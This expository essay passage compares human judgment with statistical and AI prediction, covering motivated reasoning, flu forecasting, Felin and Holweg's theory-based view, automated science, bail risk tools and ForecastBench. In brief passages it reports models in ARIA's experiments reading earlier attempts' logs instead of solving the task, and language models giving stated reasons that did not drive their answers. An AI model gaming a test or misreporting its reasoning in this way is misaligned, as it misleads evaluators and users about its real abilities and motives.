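Wishes can distort beliefs too, although this is hard to prove. If a Democrat and a Republican react differently to the same news, the reason may only be that they started with different beliefs, which Bayes' rule allows. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to exclude that explanation. Participants answered factual questions, such as the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, by giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too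 low. They then saw a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the accurate source.

A participant who follows Bayes' rule can learn nothing about the source from this message, because they have just said that both directions are equally likely. Thaler's model of motivated reasoning adds one term to the rule:

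log odds after = log odds before + log of the likelihood ratio + φ × m

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the message is if the source is accurate with how probable it is if the source is inaccurate. Here the ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0. The term m is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false. The term φ is how susceptible the person is to such wishes, and it is 0 for a perfect Bayesian.

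The analysis covered 987 Americans who had passed attention checks. Those who preferred one party rated messages that suited it as 9 percentage points more likely to be accurate than messages that did not. The gap was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics, and a preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results. Participants also trusted false messages on political topics more than true ones, because their original errors tended to be in the direction of what they wanted to be true.

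An effect of 9 points is moderate. If the two average ratings were evenly spaced around 50 per cent, party loyalty would have as much influence as a witness who is right 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the witness to the cab accident. The participants came from an online labour marketplace, and Thaler inferred their wishes from their party preference, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

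In this model, a motivated reasoner differs from a Bayesian only in the value of φ, so the difference is one of degree. Training with a proper scoring rule does not reward a predictor for favouring welcome answers. But a language model trained on human ratings could acquire a similar bias if raters prefer answers they would like to be true.

### When a simple rule forecasts better

Bayes' rule is only as good as the probabilities a person puts into it, and past data may be a poor source for these when the world is changing. Gigerenzer and others argue that people often do well in such conditions by ignoring most of the data. Their best-documented example is a comparison with Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were related to flu. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries for the first version and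 later increased the number to about 160.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses only one number. The rule predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness will equal the most recent share health authorities have reported. Between March 2007 and August 2015, this recency rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Those figures use the authorities' final, corrected reports, which nobody had at the time. With the initial reports, where available, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

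Katsikopoulos and colleagues explain the result by dividing a model's error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much its predictions would change if it were fitted to a different sample of data. Extra parameters usually reduce bias but increase variance. The recency rule has no parameters to fit, so it has no variance of this kind. It also adapts within a week, whereas Google's model, which was fitted to years in which flu peaked in winter, missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009.

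Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accepts the comparison but argues that the rule won because it adapts quickly rather than because it is simple. After a sudden change in the average level of flu, the rule makes one large error and then starts from the new level. A model built around the old average keeps making the same error until someone updates it. Castle notes that always predicting a fixed average is even simpler but usually works badly, and that a highly complex model won a recent forecasting competition. The flu data support her argument, because Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried using the figure from a year earlier, which is just as simple, and its average error was 0.73.

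She adds that the recency rule predicts too few cases when growth is exponential. If weekly cases go from 10 to 20 to 40, the rule predicts 40 for the following week, but the true figure would be 80. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues propose a second rule, which predicts that the latest trend will continue. If the trend is the change from one week to the next, this rule would predict 60, which is closer but still too low.

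The comparison does not show that people forecast flu better than machines, because no person made a forecast in it. A computer can apply the recency rule as easily as a person can. Google Flu Trends, which closed in 2015, was a weighted sum of search counts. Simple human rules and complex models differ in degree. The difference depends on how stable the world is, and someone still has to notice when old data no longer apply.

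### Values that people work out as they decide

The doctor's table contains losses of 10 and 100, but patients often don't have such numbers in mind already. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of winning a small amount and the other with a low chance of winning a larger amount. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. No single set of utilities fits both answers. Psychologists often interpret such reversals as evidence that people construct some preferences when they are asked a question, and that different questions draw attention to different features.

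This creates a problem for Ramsey's and Savage's methods, which need preferences to stay consistent. It also limits what a machine can do by predicting what people want. Whether a patient has an infection doesn't depend on what the doctor asks, but a patient who has never compared a week of nausea with a small risk of hospital may have no preference yet for a machine to predict. The machine could predict what the patient would say after a particular conversation, but someone would have to choose that conversation. When a person has to construct a preference, predicting it is a different kind of task from forming it. Many preferences don't have to be constructed, and people don't need to deliberate to know that they would rather be healthy.

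People also hold some values that they will not trade away. A patient may refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, for example, whatever the medical benefit. It is more natural to treat this refusal as a constraint, which removes transfusion from the list of options before anyone calculates anything, than as a very large loss. A large enough benefit would outweigh any finite loss, even 1 million. If the loss were infinite, a hospital with a 1 per cent chance of transfusing the patient and one with a 50 per cent chance would have the same infinite expected loss, even though the first is much safer. A constraint differs in kind from a utility, although a programmer can write either into software.

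Even considering such a trade can seem wrong. Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2000 that people condemned a fictional hospital administrator who weighed a child's life against money, and that they thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. Real hospitals have limited budgets and make such trades all the time, so a value that people describe as absolute may not be absolute in practice.

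The textbook model also separates beliefs from values, so how bad an outcome would be does not affect how likely a person thinks it is. Thaler's participants mixed the two, which can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a patient's true probability of infection is 0.05, but the doctor is so worried about the harm of an untreated infection that it feels like 0.12. Because 0.12 is above the cut-off of 0.1, the doctor treats the patient, for a loss of 10, when waiting had an expected loss of only 5. The doctor has counted the harm twice, once in the probability and again in the cut-off. A separate forecast would help prevent this error.

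But values can properly affect how much evidence a person requires before acting on a conclusion. *Reasons* (2002), a paper on the theory of argument, maintains that the amount required depends on the purpose of the reasoning. A doctor may need stronger evidence to tell a patient they are infected than to reserve a room, and can apply both standards without changing the credence of 0.15.

### Reasons that a person can give and answer for

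A doctor who says "I will treat this patient tonight" is stating an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Even if they are right, the belief has a different basis from a forecast. A predictor with access to the doctor's past orders might give a 95 per cent chance that the doctor will treat, because the doctor usually has. But the treatment is justified because an untreated infection would be much worse than the side effects, not because the doctor usually treats.

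Blame also seems to require more than a probability. Jackson describes an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak in which someone's phone disappears from a room that contained only Jake and Barbara. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the probability that Jake took it is 10/11. Buchak argues that the owner still should not believe that he did, because there is no evidence about Jake in particular. A court would probably not convict him on that statistic either. Buchak holds that people base praise and blame on beliefs, and that a high credence is not enough.

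People sometimes give explanations that had little to do with what they did, and Sarfati and colleagues found the same in the written reasoning of language models. The accuracy of stated reasons is therefore a matter of degree, but only people can be answerable for them, which is a difference in kind. A patient can ask the doctor to defend the decision, and the doctor can admit a mistake, apologise or lose the right to practise. None of this applies to a forecast of 0.15, even an inaccurate one. Saying that the software displayed 0.15 explains the doctor's credence, but the doctor still has to defend the 10 and the 100.

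## Beliefs that go beyond the available data

Thaler's participants became easier to mislead when they let their wishes influence their beliefs. Psychologists usually treat beliefs that the evidence does not support as errors of this kind, but Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that such beliefs can also be the starting point for new knowledge. They oppose the view that better prediction will let computers take over decisions made under uncertainty. Daniel Kahneman, for example, advised replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible".

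Felin and Holweg argue that a predictor learns from existing data, so its confidence in a claim can only be as strong as those data warrant. A person can believe something that lacks support in the data or even goes against them, which they call data-belief asymmetry. The belief achieves nothing by itself, but it may lead the person to build a causal theory of what someone would have to do to make it come true, and then to run the experiments that the theory suggests. Those experiments produce new data, which may show that the belief was right.

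As evidence that people go beyond their data, Felin and Holweg compare how children and language models learn language. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, whereas Felin and Holweg estimate that the large models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Children still produce sentences unlike any they have heard. The comparison is not quite fair, as Felin and Holweg partly acknowledge, because a child also learns through sight and touch and inherits a brain shaped by a long evolutionary history.

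Felin and Holweg also argue that rival firms using the same prediction software on the same data will arrive at similar plans, so to do better than its rivals, a firm has to see value where they see none. They accept that prediction works well for routine decisions that closely resemble past ones.

### Powered flight

The main example is the aeroplane. In 1888, the American scientist Joseph LeConte argued that human flight was impossible because no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds. Ostriches and emus can't fly, and the heaviest birds that can, such as bustards, struggle to take off. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added in 1901 that the most numerous fliers are small insects, and that no combination of materials would make human flight possible. Failed attempts seemed to support them. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and the scientist Samuel Langley's machine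 failed in front of a large audience in the autumn of 1903. The *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903.

Felin and Holweg conclude that no rational Bayesian should have believed in powered flight. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". But he and his brother Orville asked why earlier attempts had failed, and they divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. LeConte had considered how much birds weigh, but the Wrights learned from watching how birds position their wings when they turn.

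Felin and Holweg admit that they chose this case because they knew how it ended, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. For each inventor like the Wrights, there may have been many forgotten ones who held their beliefs just as firmly and were wrong.

It is also doubtful that the Wrights' belief went against the evidence. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before he died, so people already knew that a machine heavier than air could carry a person. LeConte based his limit on animals that fly by muscle power, so it is weak evidence about a machine with an engine. A forecaster who compared the planned aeroplane with gliders would have given it a better chance than one who compared it with birds such as turkeys. Felin and Holweg report that the brothers became more confident as they studied the mechanics of flight, as one would expect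 if they were following evidence that was better than LeConte's.

### A language model in 1633

Felin and Holweg's other example is a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything published up to 1633, the year the Inquisition condemned Galileo. Nearly all the texts on astronomy follow Aristotle and Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, and report that their system predicts the planets' movements well. Felin and Holweg expect the model to describe Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun as delusional. They think it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular with educated people. In their view, a language model's only access to truth is through how often people have written something.

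This is a reasonable description of a base model, whose training penalises it for failing to predict text. It is less convincing as an argument about prediction in general, because a predictor could learn from observations of the planets. In 1627, Johannes Kepler published tables based on planets that orbit the Sun, and they were more accurate than the older tables. A proper scoring rule applied to the positions of planets would therefore have favoured Kepler over Ptolemy. Galileo had also observed that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's system could not explain. So some of the data available in 1633 supported Galileo, even though most of the books contradicted him. But Felin and Holweg are right that someone had to point a telescope at Venus to get that observation, which a model that only continues text can't do.

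Developers have since built models with similar limits on their training data. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is one version of a model trained on text from before 1900. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics test. But the developer did part of the work of discovery by selecting the observations, already knowing which ones had turned out to matter. The programmer Simon Willison has written about another model, trained on text from before 1931. Its makers ask whether such models can invent things from after their cut-off date. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

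### Acting on an unlikely idea

Even if the evidence for flight had been poor, the Wrights could have had good reason to experiment without believing in it. Suppose an inventor has a credence of 0.01 that a design will work. A trial costs 1 and would settle the question, and success is worth 500. The expected gain from running the trial is

0.01 × 500 − 1 = 4

The inventor should therefore run the trial despite being 99 per cent sure that it will fail. The trial is worth running for anyone who thinks the chance of success is above 0.2 per cent, so two people could both consider flight very unlikely and still disagree about whether to try.

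A cheap test can be worthwhile even when the full project is not. If the machine costs 100 to build, building it immediately has an expected gain of 0.01 × 500 − 100, or −95. Now suppose a wind-tunnel test costs 1 and reliably shows whether the machine would fly. The inventor will pay for the machine only if the test succeeds, so the expected gain is 0.01 × (500 − 100) − 1, or 3. Felin and Holweg complain that models of rational belief do not explain where new data come from. Expected utility explains at least part of this, because people can use it to work out when new data are worth paying for.

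Felin and Holweg propose measuring a belief by how ready someone is to act on it, and they cite Ramsey in support. But Ramsey's method also accounts for what the person stands to gain. An inventor who spends a fortune on a 0.01 chance may simply value flying very highly.

Their case is stronger on persistence. Suppose a trial of a sound idea succeeds only half the time. The first trial then has a 0.005 chance of success and an expected gain of 1.5. If it fails, Bayes' rule lowers the inventor's credence in the idea from 0.01 to about 0.005, and the expected gain from a second trial is about 0.26. After a second failure, another trial would lose 0.37 on average, so the inventor should stop. Someone with an unshakeable belief would continue and occasionally be proved right.

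Unshakeable beliefs are expensive, though, when many people hold them. Suppose 100 inventors each have a different idea with a 0.01 chance of being sound. If one trial were enough to settle each idea, they would spend 100 in total for an expected prize of 500. If they all refused to accept failure and ran ten trials each, they would spend almost 1,000 for the same expected prize.

Felin and Holweg could reply that few people would risk their lives for years on a 1 per cent chance, so inventors need to believe in what they are doing. This may well be true of people, although Bratman's idea of acceptance offers an alternative. The Wrights could have planned a season of experiments on the assumption that flight was possible without being confident that it was. In either case, the belief would make up for a limit on human motivation. A machine that ran trials whenever the expected gain was positive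 would not need it.

### Thinking of the hypothesis

Felin and Holweg's better answer to the calculation is that it leaves out the steps that come before it. Someone has to think of the design, the trial and what success would look like before anyone can multiply 0.01 by 500, and expected utility takes all of these as given. Someone must also decide which data matter. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "things are not labeled evidence in nature". Nothing in the records on birds shows whether weight, feathers, flapping or wing shape is the important factor, so a person needs some theory before deciding what to measure.

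The same problem can arise in the hospital. If a chemical in the ward's water is causing the patients' symptoms, someone has to think of testing the water, and a forecast of 0.15 would give them no reason to.

This answer changes the argument, however, because people can think of a hypothesis without believing it. LeConte and Newcomb had thought of human flight, since they argued against it. The Wrights added a way of dividing the problem into parts that they could test separately. The important question about machines is therefore whether they can come up with useful hypotheses and tests, not whether they can believe something against the evidence.

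### Machines that form and test hypotheses

Felin and Holweg discussed AI as it stood in 2024, and they accept that future systems might reproduce the kinds of reasoning they consider human. Rosco Hunter's *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), which responded to an early version of their paper, argues that existing models already could. Hunter asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it answered no. When Hunter told it to be a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, it answered that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles.

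Two replies from one model are weak evidence. The model wrote something contrarian because a person asked it to, and it did nothing to check whether the idea was true. Strange hypotheses are easy to produce, but it is hard to identify the few that deserve a trial. Hunter's other, better argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and a model might learn to choose the next action much as it learns to predict the next word. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a system that can't act on its environment can't produce new knowledge about it.

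Machines were running their own experiments long before 2024. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic. It chose experiments that would help distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King calls it the first machine to make new scientific discoveries in this way. He and his colleagues reported in 2009 that they had confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

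Adam shows that a system can create new data without believing anything against the evidence. It needed only several hypotheses with probabilities and a way of choosing between experiments. But people had given it the logical language in which it expressed its hypotheses, and King says that nobody has yet solved how a machine could invent concepts its designers did not specify. He is enthusiastic about automating science, yet he agrees with Felin and Holweg that prediction is not enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but King points out that people usually give a predictive model its problem, data and measure of success.

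Newer systems use language models to suggest hypotheses. King describes two of them. In Co-Scientist, several AI agents propose, debate and rank ideas in biomedicine. The AI Scientist starts with an idea, runs computer experiments, writes a paper and puts it through a simulated peer review, which cannot establish that a finding is true. When a company or research group credits a discovery to its own system, other laboratories need to repeat the result. They also need to know what the researchers had told the system beforehand, so they can tell whether the hypothesis came from the system or the researchers.

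Claims about mathematics are easier to check. If a developer publishes a proof in a formal language, a computer program can verify each step, so nobody has to rely on the developer's word. A result with an informal proof is only a claim until experts have studied the proof. Felin and Holweg wrote that language models cannot generate new knowledge except by random flukes. Any verified proof by such a model is evidence against this if nobody had proved the theorem before. It is weaker evidence against their point about hypotheses, because mathematicians have often stated the conjecture already and the system only has to find a proof.

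Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, divides the problem in a similar way in *LLMs can't jump*. He argues that generative AI has mastered induction (finding statistical patterns) and is quickly mastering deduction, including formal proof, but lacks a mechanism for abduction (coming up with a new explanation). His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with few observations to guide him. Zahavy's claim, made in January 2026, is about current designs, and later systems could refute it.

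A fair test would need problems whose answers a model has not seen. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has called for tests of whether models can challenge what they learned in training and ask questions that open up new research. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) has placed models in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they must work out by experiment. In early runs, when old logs were visible, the models sometimes tried to read earlier attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. Claims about AI discoveries in the real world face a similar problem, because the answer may already be in the literature.

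### Founders who learn to form and test theories

Researchers have also tested the human side of the argument, mostly on people starting businesses. Felin and Holweg's paper belongs to a school of management research called the theory-based view. *Theory-Based Decisions*, an overview by proponents of this view, recommends that founders and managers act like scientists by developing their own theory of how the business will create value, working out what must be true for it to succeed, and testing those assumptions.

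*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 759 firms. The first trial, in Milan in 2016, had 116 founders, and the others took place in Milan, Turin and London over the next three years. In each trial, the researchers taught a randomly chosen group of founders to form and test theories. These founders were more likely to abandon their idea and more likely to make one or two radical changes to their product or choice of customers. They were less likely to make no radical changes or more than two. Their firms performed better on average.

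The training led founders to drop more ideas in all three new trials, which makes this the most reliable of these findings. The results on radical changes are less consistent. The first trial found that training increased them, while an earlier version of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that training reduced them. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists no independent confirmation of the combined results.

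Felin and Holweg praise people who, like the Wrights, keep a belief when the evidence is against it, but the clearest effect of teaching founders to use theories was that more of them gave up. Camuffo and colleagues think the training instilled "methodic doubt", because founders who spelled out their assumptions noticed more ways the idea could fail and wanted better evidence before continuing. The higher dropout rate can be reconciled with Felin and Holweg's view if the main benefit of a theory is to help people work out which evidence is worth getting, whether it ends up supporting the idea or not.

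A trial in Tanzania gives more direct evidence about theories. In *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value*, Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned agricultural entrepreneurs to a course on collecting evidence or a course that also taught them to form a theory. The second group's businesses performed better afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these entrepreneurs made more coordinated changes to both the core of the business and its daily operations. *Theory-Based Decisions* also reports a study of 308 Italian founders by Gambardella and Messinese. Founders who started with a theory did better on average than those who acted first, but combining the two approaches worked best for the more innovative projects.

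The trials support the claim that theories help people, but they didn't include a machine, so they can't show that people have an ability that machines lack. They also didn't single out founders whose beliefs went against the evidence.

### Whether this kind of learning is Bayesian

Felin and Holweg contrast human theorising with Bayesian updating, but others in the same school see no conflict. Camuffo and colleagues describe a founder's belief as a subjective probability, which the founder updates by Bayes' rule using the results of experiments. Zellweger and Zenger, in *Entrepreneurs as Scientists*, likewise treat a founder's theory as a prior. On this account, founders differ from one another because they start from different priors, as Savage allowed, and can all learn from evidence in the same way.

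Timo Ehrig and Nicolai Foss have raised two objections, which Zenger (2022) summarises in *Entrepreneurs as Scientists, Bayesian Inference, and Belief Revision*. One is that a theory is a bundle of connected assumptions, and nobody can test the whole bundle at once. Suppose the Wrights had given a credence of 0.5 to each of three independent assumptions: that their wings produced enough lift, that their engine was powerful enough and that the pilot could steer. A flight that needs all three to be true has a 0.125 chance of success. After a failed flight, Bayes' rule lowers the credence in each assumption from 0.5 to only about 0.43, and doesn't show which one to fix. But Bayes' rule works for a test of the wings alone, and Ehrig and Foss accept that founders can test individual assumptions in this way.

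Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that founders often meet surprises they had not listed as possibilities, and Bayes' rule can only move probability between possibilities already on the list. A possibility with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever happens. A founder can reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of" and increase it when predictions keep failing, and a programmer could build the same precaution into a predictor. A rise in that probability would signal that the list is incomplete, but someone or something would still have to think of what to add.

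## Who predicts more accurately, people or machines

Most forecasts in hospitals, courts and colleges answer familiar questions, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. These questions don't require a new hypothesis, and records show what happened in thousands of similar cases. Psychologists have compared people with formulas on such questions since the 1940s.

### Clinicians and formulas

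In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 early studies in which professionals and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes, mainly success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the professionals. In a typical study, 14 counsellors predicted the first-year grades of college students. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could read the student's school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

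In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. A mechanical prediction is one made by a fixed procedure that always turns the same information into the same forecast. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. Compared with mechanical prediction, experienced clinicians did no better than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did worse when they had interviewed the person.

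Clinicians rarely predicted more accurately than a procedure that costs almost nothing to run. But the two were nearly tied in a large share of these studies, so the evidence doesn't show that clinicians forecast badly.

### Why crude formulas do well

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed how simple a successful formula could be. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he put several measurements on a common scale and added them with equal weights instead of fitting the weights to data. One example covered 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whose teachers later rated their progress. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equal-weight sum of three measurements (undergraduate grades, an admissions test and the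 selectivity of the student's previous college) had a correlation of 0.48. With fitted weights, the correlation was only 0.38 for students outside the sample used for fitting, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance.

The main advantage of such a sum is that it is consistent. A committee member who is tired, or who has just read an outstanding application, may rate the same file differently on another day. If the committee had used the same sum, but each rating had also moved up or down at random by amounts that varied as much as the sum itself, the correlation would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.48/√2, or 0.34. Dawes also reported that a formula fitted to the committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.25, higher than the committee's 0.19. The formula did better because it kept the committee's general policy and dropped the random variation.

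People still had to choose the three measurements and know that higher grades are a good sign. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the measurements.

The Oregon comparison is also somewhat unfair to the committee. Only admitted students received later ratings, so the committee got no credit for rejecting applicants who would have done badly. The committee's ratings also varied less among admitted students than among all applicants, which tends to lower their correlation with the later ratings.

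### The broken leg

Meehl described one kind of case where a person should abandon the formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 0.9 probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to appear in the data, but anybody can see that the professor will stay at home.

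The example works because a broken leg is strong evidence. The odds that he will go are 9 to 1, so a new fact makes staying at home the more likely outcome only if that fact is more than nine times as probable when he stays at home as when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this condition. Looking tired at lunch doesn't, though it might still persuade a colleague that he will stay at home.

Which facts count as broken legs also depends on what information the machine receives. Meehl's formula had only three inputs. A language model with access to the professor's messages might detect the accident, though it would still miss anything nobody had written down.

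### Bail and the missing outcomes

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home or must wait in jail for the trial. The decision depends heavily on a forecast of whether the defendant will return to court and avoid another arrest. Courts record both outcomes for released defendants, which makes bail useful for comparing human and machine predictions. But nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

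Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 50 of them have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back. If released, 5 of these 50 would miss their court date, compared with 20 of the other 50. The judge sees the relatives and releases only the first group. The data then contain 50 releases and 5 missed dates, so a formula trained on these data gives all 100 defendants a 10 per cent risk. If the court followed the formula and released everyone, it would expect 10 missed dates and get 25.

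*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to reduce this problem. It uses court records from New York City, where chance largely determined which judge heard a case and some judges released many more people than others. If, for example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, the two sets of defendants should be alike, because chance assigned the cases. The researchers can have the algorithm "jail" the 10 people with the highest predicted risk among the 90 whom the lenient judges released, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Both groups were actually released, so the researchers know what everyone in the comparison did.

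The comparison also can't cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the results under a range of assumptions about what judges might have seen that wasn't in the records. They also chose a setting where the law required judges to consider only risk. Elsewhere a judge may jail someone as punishment, and treating that decision as a bad forecast would be a mistake.

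In these simulations, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly meant missing a court date. The figures are estimates from historical data for one city and a purpose-built algorithm, not results from a court that used it.

The study also suggests where judges went wrong. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that the stricter judges jailed additional defendants from every level of predicted risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, just as Dawes's model of the admissions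 committee had done better than the committee.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm only in the cases where they made such errors improved the results. Whether replacing them in every case improved the results depended on how one weighs jailing a harmless person against releasing a dangerous one.

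### Risk scores that courts use

The algorithm in the New York study was more sophisticated than most of the tools in American courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of advanced machine learning in this field, at the Pennsylvania parole board. Most courts use scores from older statistical methods that add up points for things like age and past convictions. Machine learning doesn't reliably beat these methods in simulations of crime prediction, possibly because the data contain few measurements and no complicated patterns.

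Researchers usually test such scores with a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend (or miss court) than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One review of six American pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another, of nine tools used in sentencing, found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, and a wider range in smaller ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have predictive power, but that the evidence is too weak to establish which is best or how well any would work elsewhere. Few studies report calibration. Many also count rearrests instead of crimes, so their results depend partly on where the police choose to look.

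Research comparing risk scores with judges is difficult, and its results are mixed. In laboratory experiments, ordinary people who read short descriptions of defendants have sometimes matched a risk score and sometimes done worse. They did best in an experiment that told them after each answer whether they were right, which is feedback that judges don't get. Such experiments also give people a tidy list of relevant facts, while judges have to deal with police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner.

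Field studies also have conflicting results. The New York algorithm appeared to outperform judges, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, made more errors than judges who decided without it. It more often recommended harsh bail for people who would not have reoffended. The two studies tested different machines, so both may be right, and there is no single answer to whether machines outperform judges.

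Judges also do not necessarily use their extra information well. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of the participants. These judges were already using a crude formula, but they did not apply it with the consistency that makes such formulas useful.

### The case against predicting individuals' futures

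A model with an AUC of 0.7 may predict more accurately than a judge and still be a poor basis for putting someone in jail. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which criticizes using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding how to treat the person based on that prediction. They identified 47 applications and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, child protection and hiring.

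Wang and colleagues argue that the same faults recur across the applications they examine and that better engineering can't remove them. The recorded outcome often differs from what people care about, as when a tool predicts arrests rather than crimes. The people in the training data differ from those the tool later assesses. An accurate forecast may also lead to a poor decision if it doesn't show which action would help. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show why such a tool is legitimate, because accuracy alone doesn't justify it.

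They claim that an individual's future is hard to predict by any method. The best evidence comes from a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020. In it, 160 research teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 measurements from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. For school grades and material hardship, the best models reduced the average squared error by only about 20 per cent compared with predicting the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, the reduction was about 5 per cent. A simple formula with four measurements did nearly as well as the best models.

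This result counts against people as much as machines, because nothing suggests that a social worker would have predicted the outcomes better. If a judge has to base the decision on risk, the more accurate forecast is still better, even if it is weak. The critique is stronger where there is an alternative to sorting people by risk. For example, a court could send every defendant a reminder of the court date, which requires no forecast.

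### Language models and expert forecasters

While a bail score predicts only one kind of outcome, a language model can be asked almost any question about the future, so researchers compare language models with people who forecast world events. The most accurate of these people are called superforecasters, a name from tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues.

The benchmark ForecastBench tests models on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how published figures, such as share prices, will change. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. The benchmark uses the Brier score, adjusted for difficulty because some participants face harder questions than others. On a market question, a forecaster's score depends on how much it improves on the market's score. ForecastBench then converts the results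 to an index on which 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains.

Superforecasters clearly beat the best language model when the ForecastBench benchmark began in 2024. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. These systems combine several models with software that searches for news.

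The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the new systems answered later questions, so the result relies on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised this objection in April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

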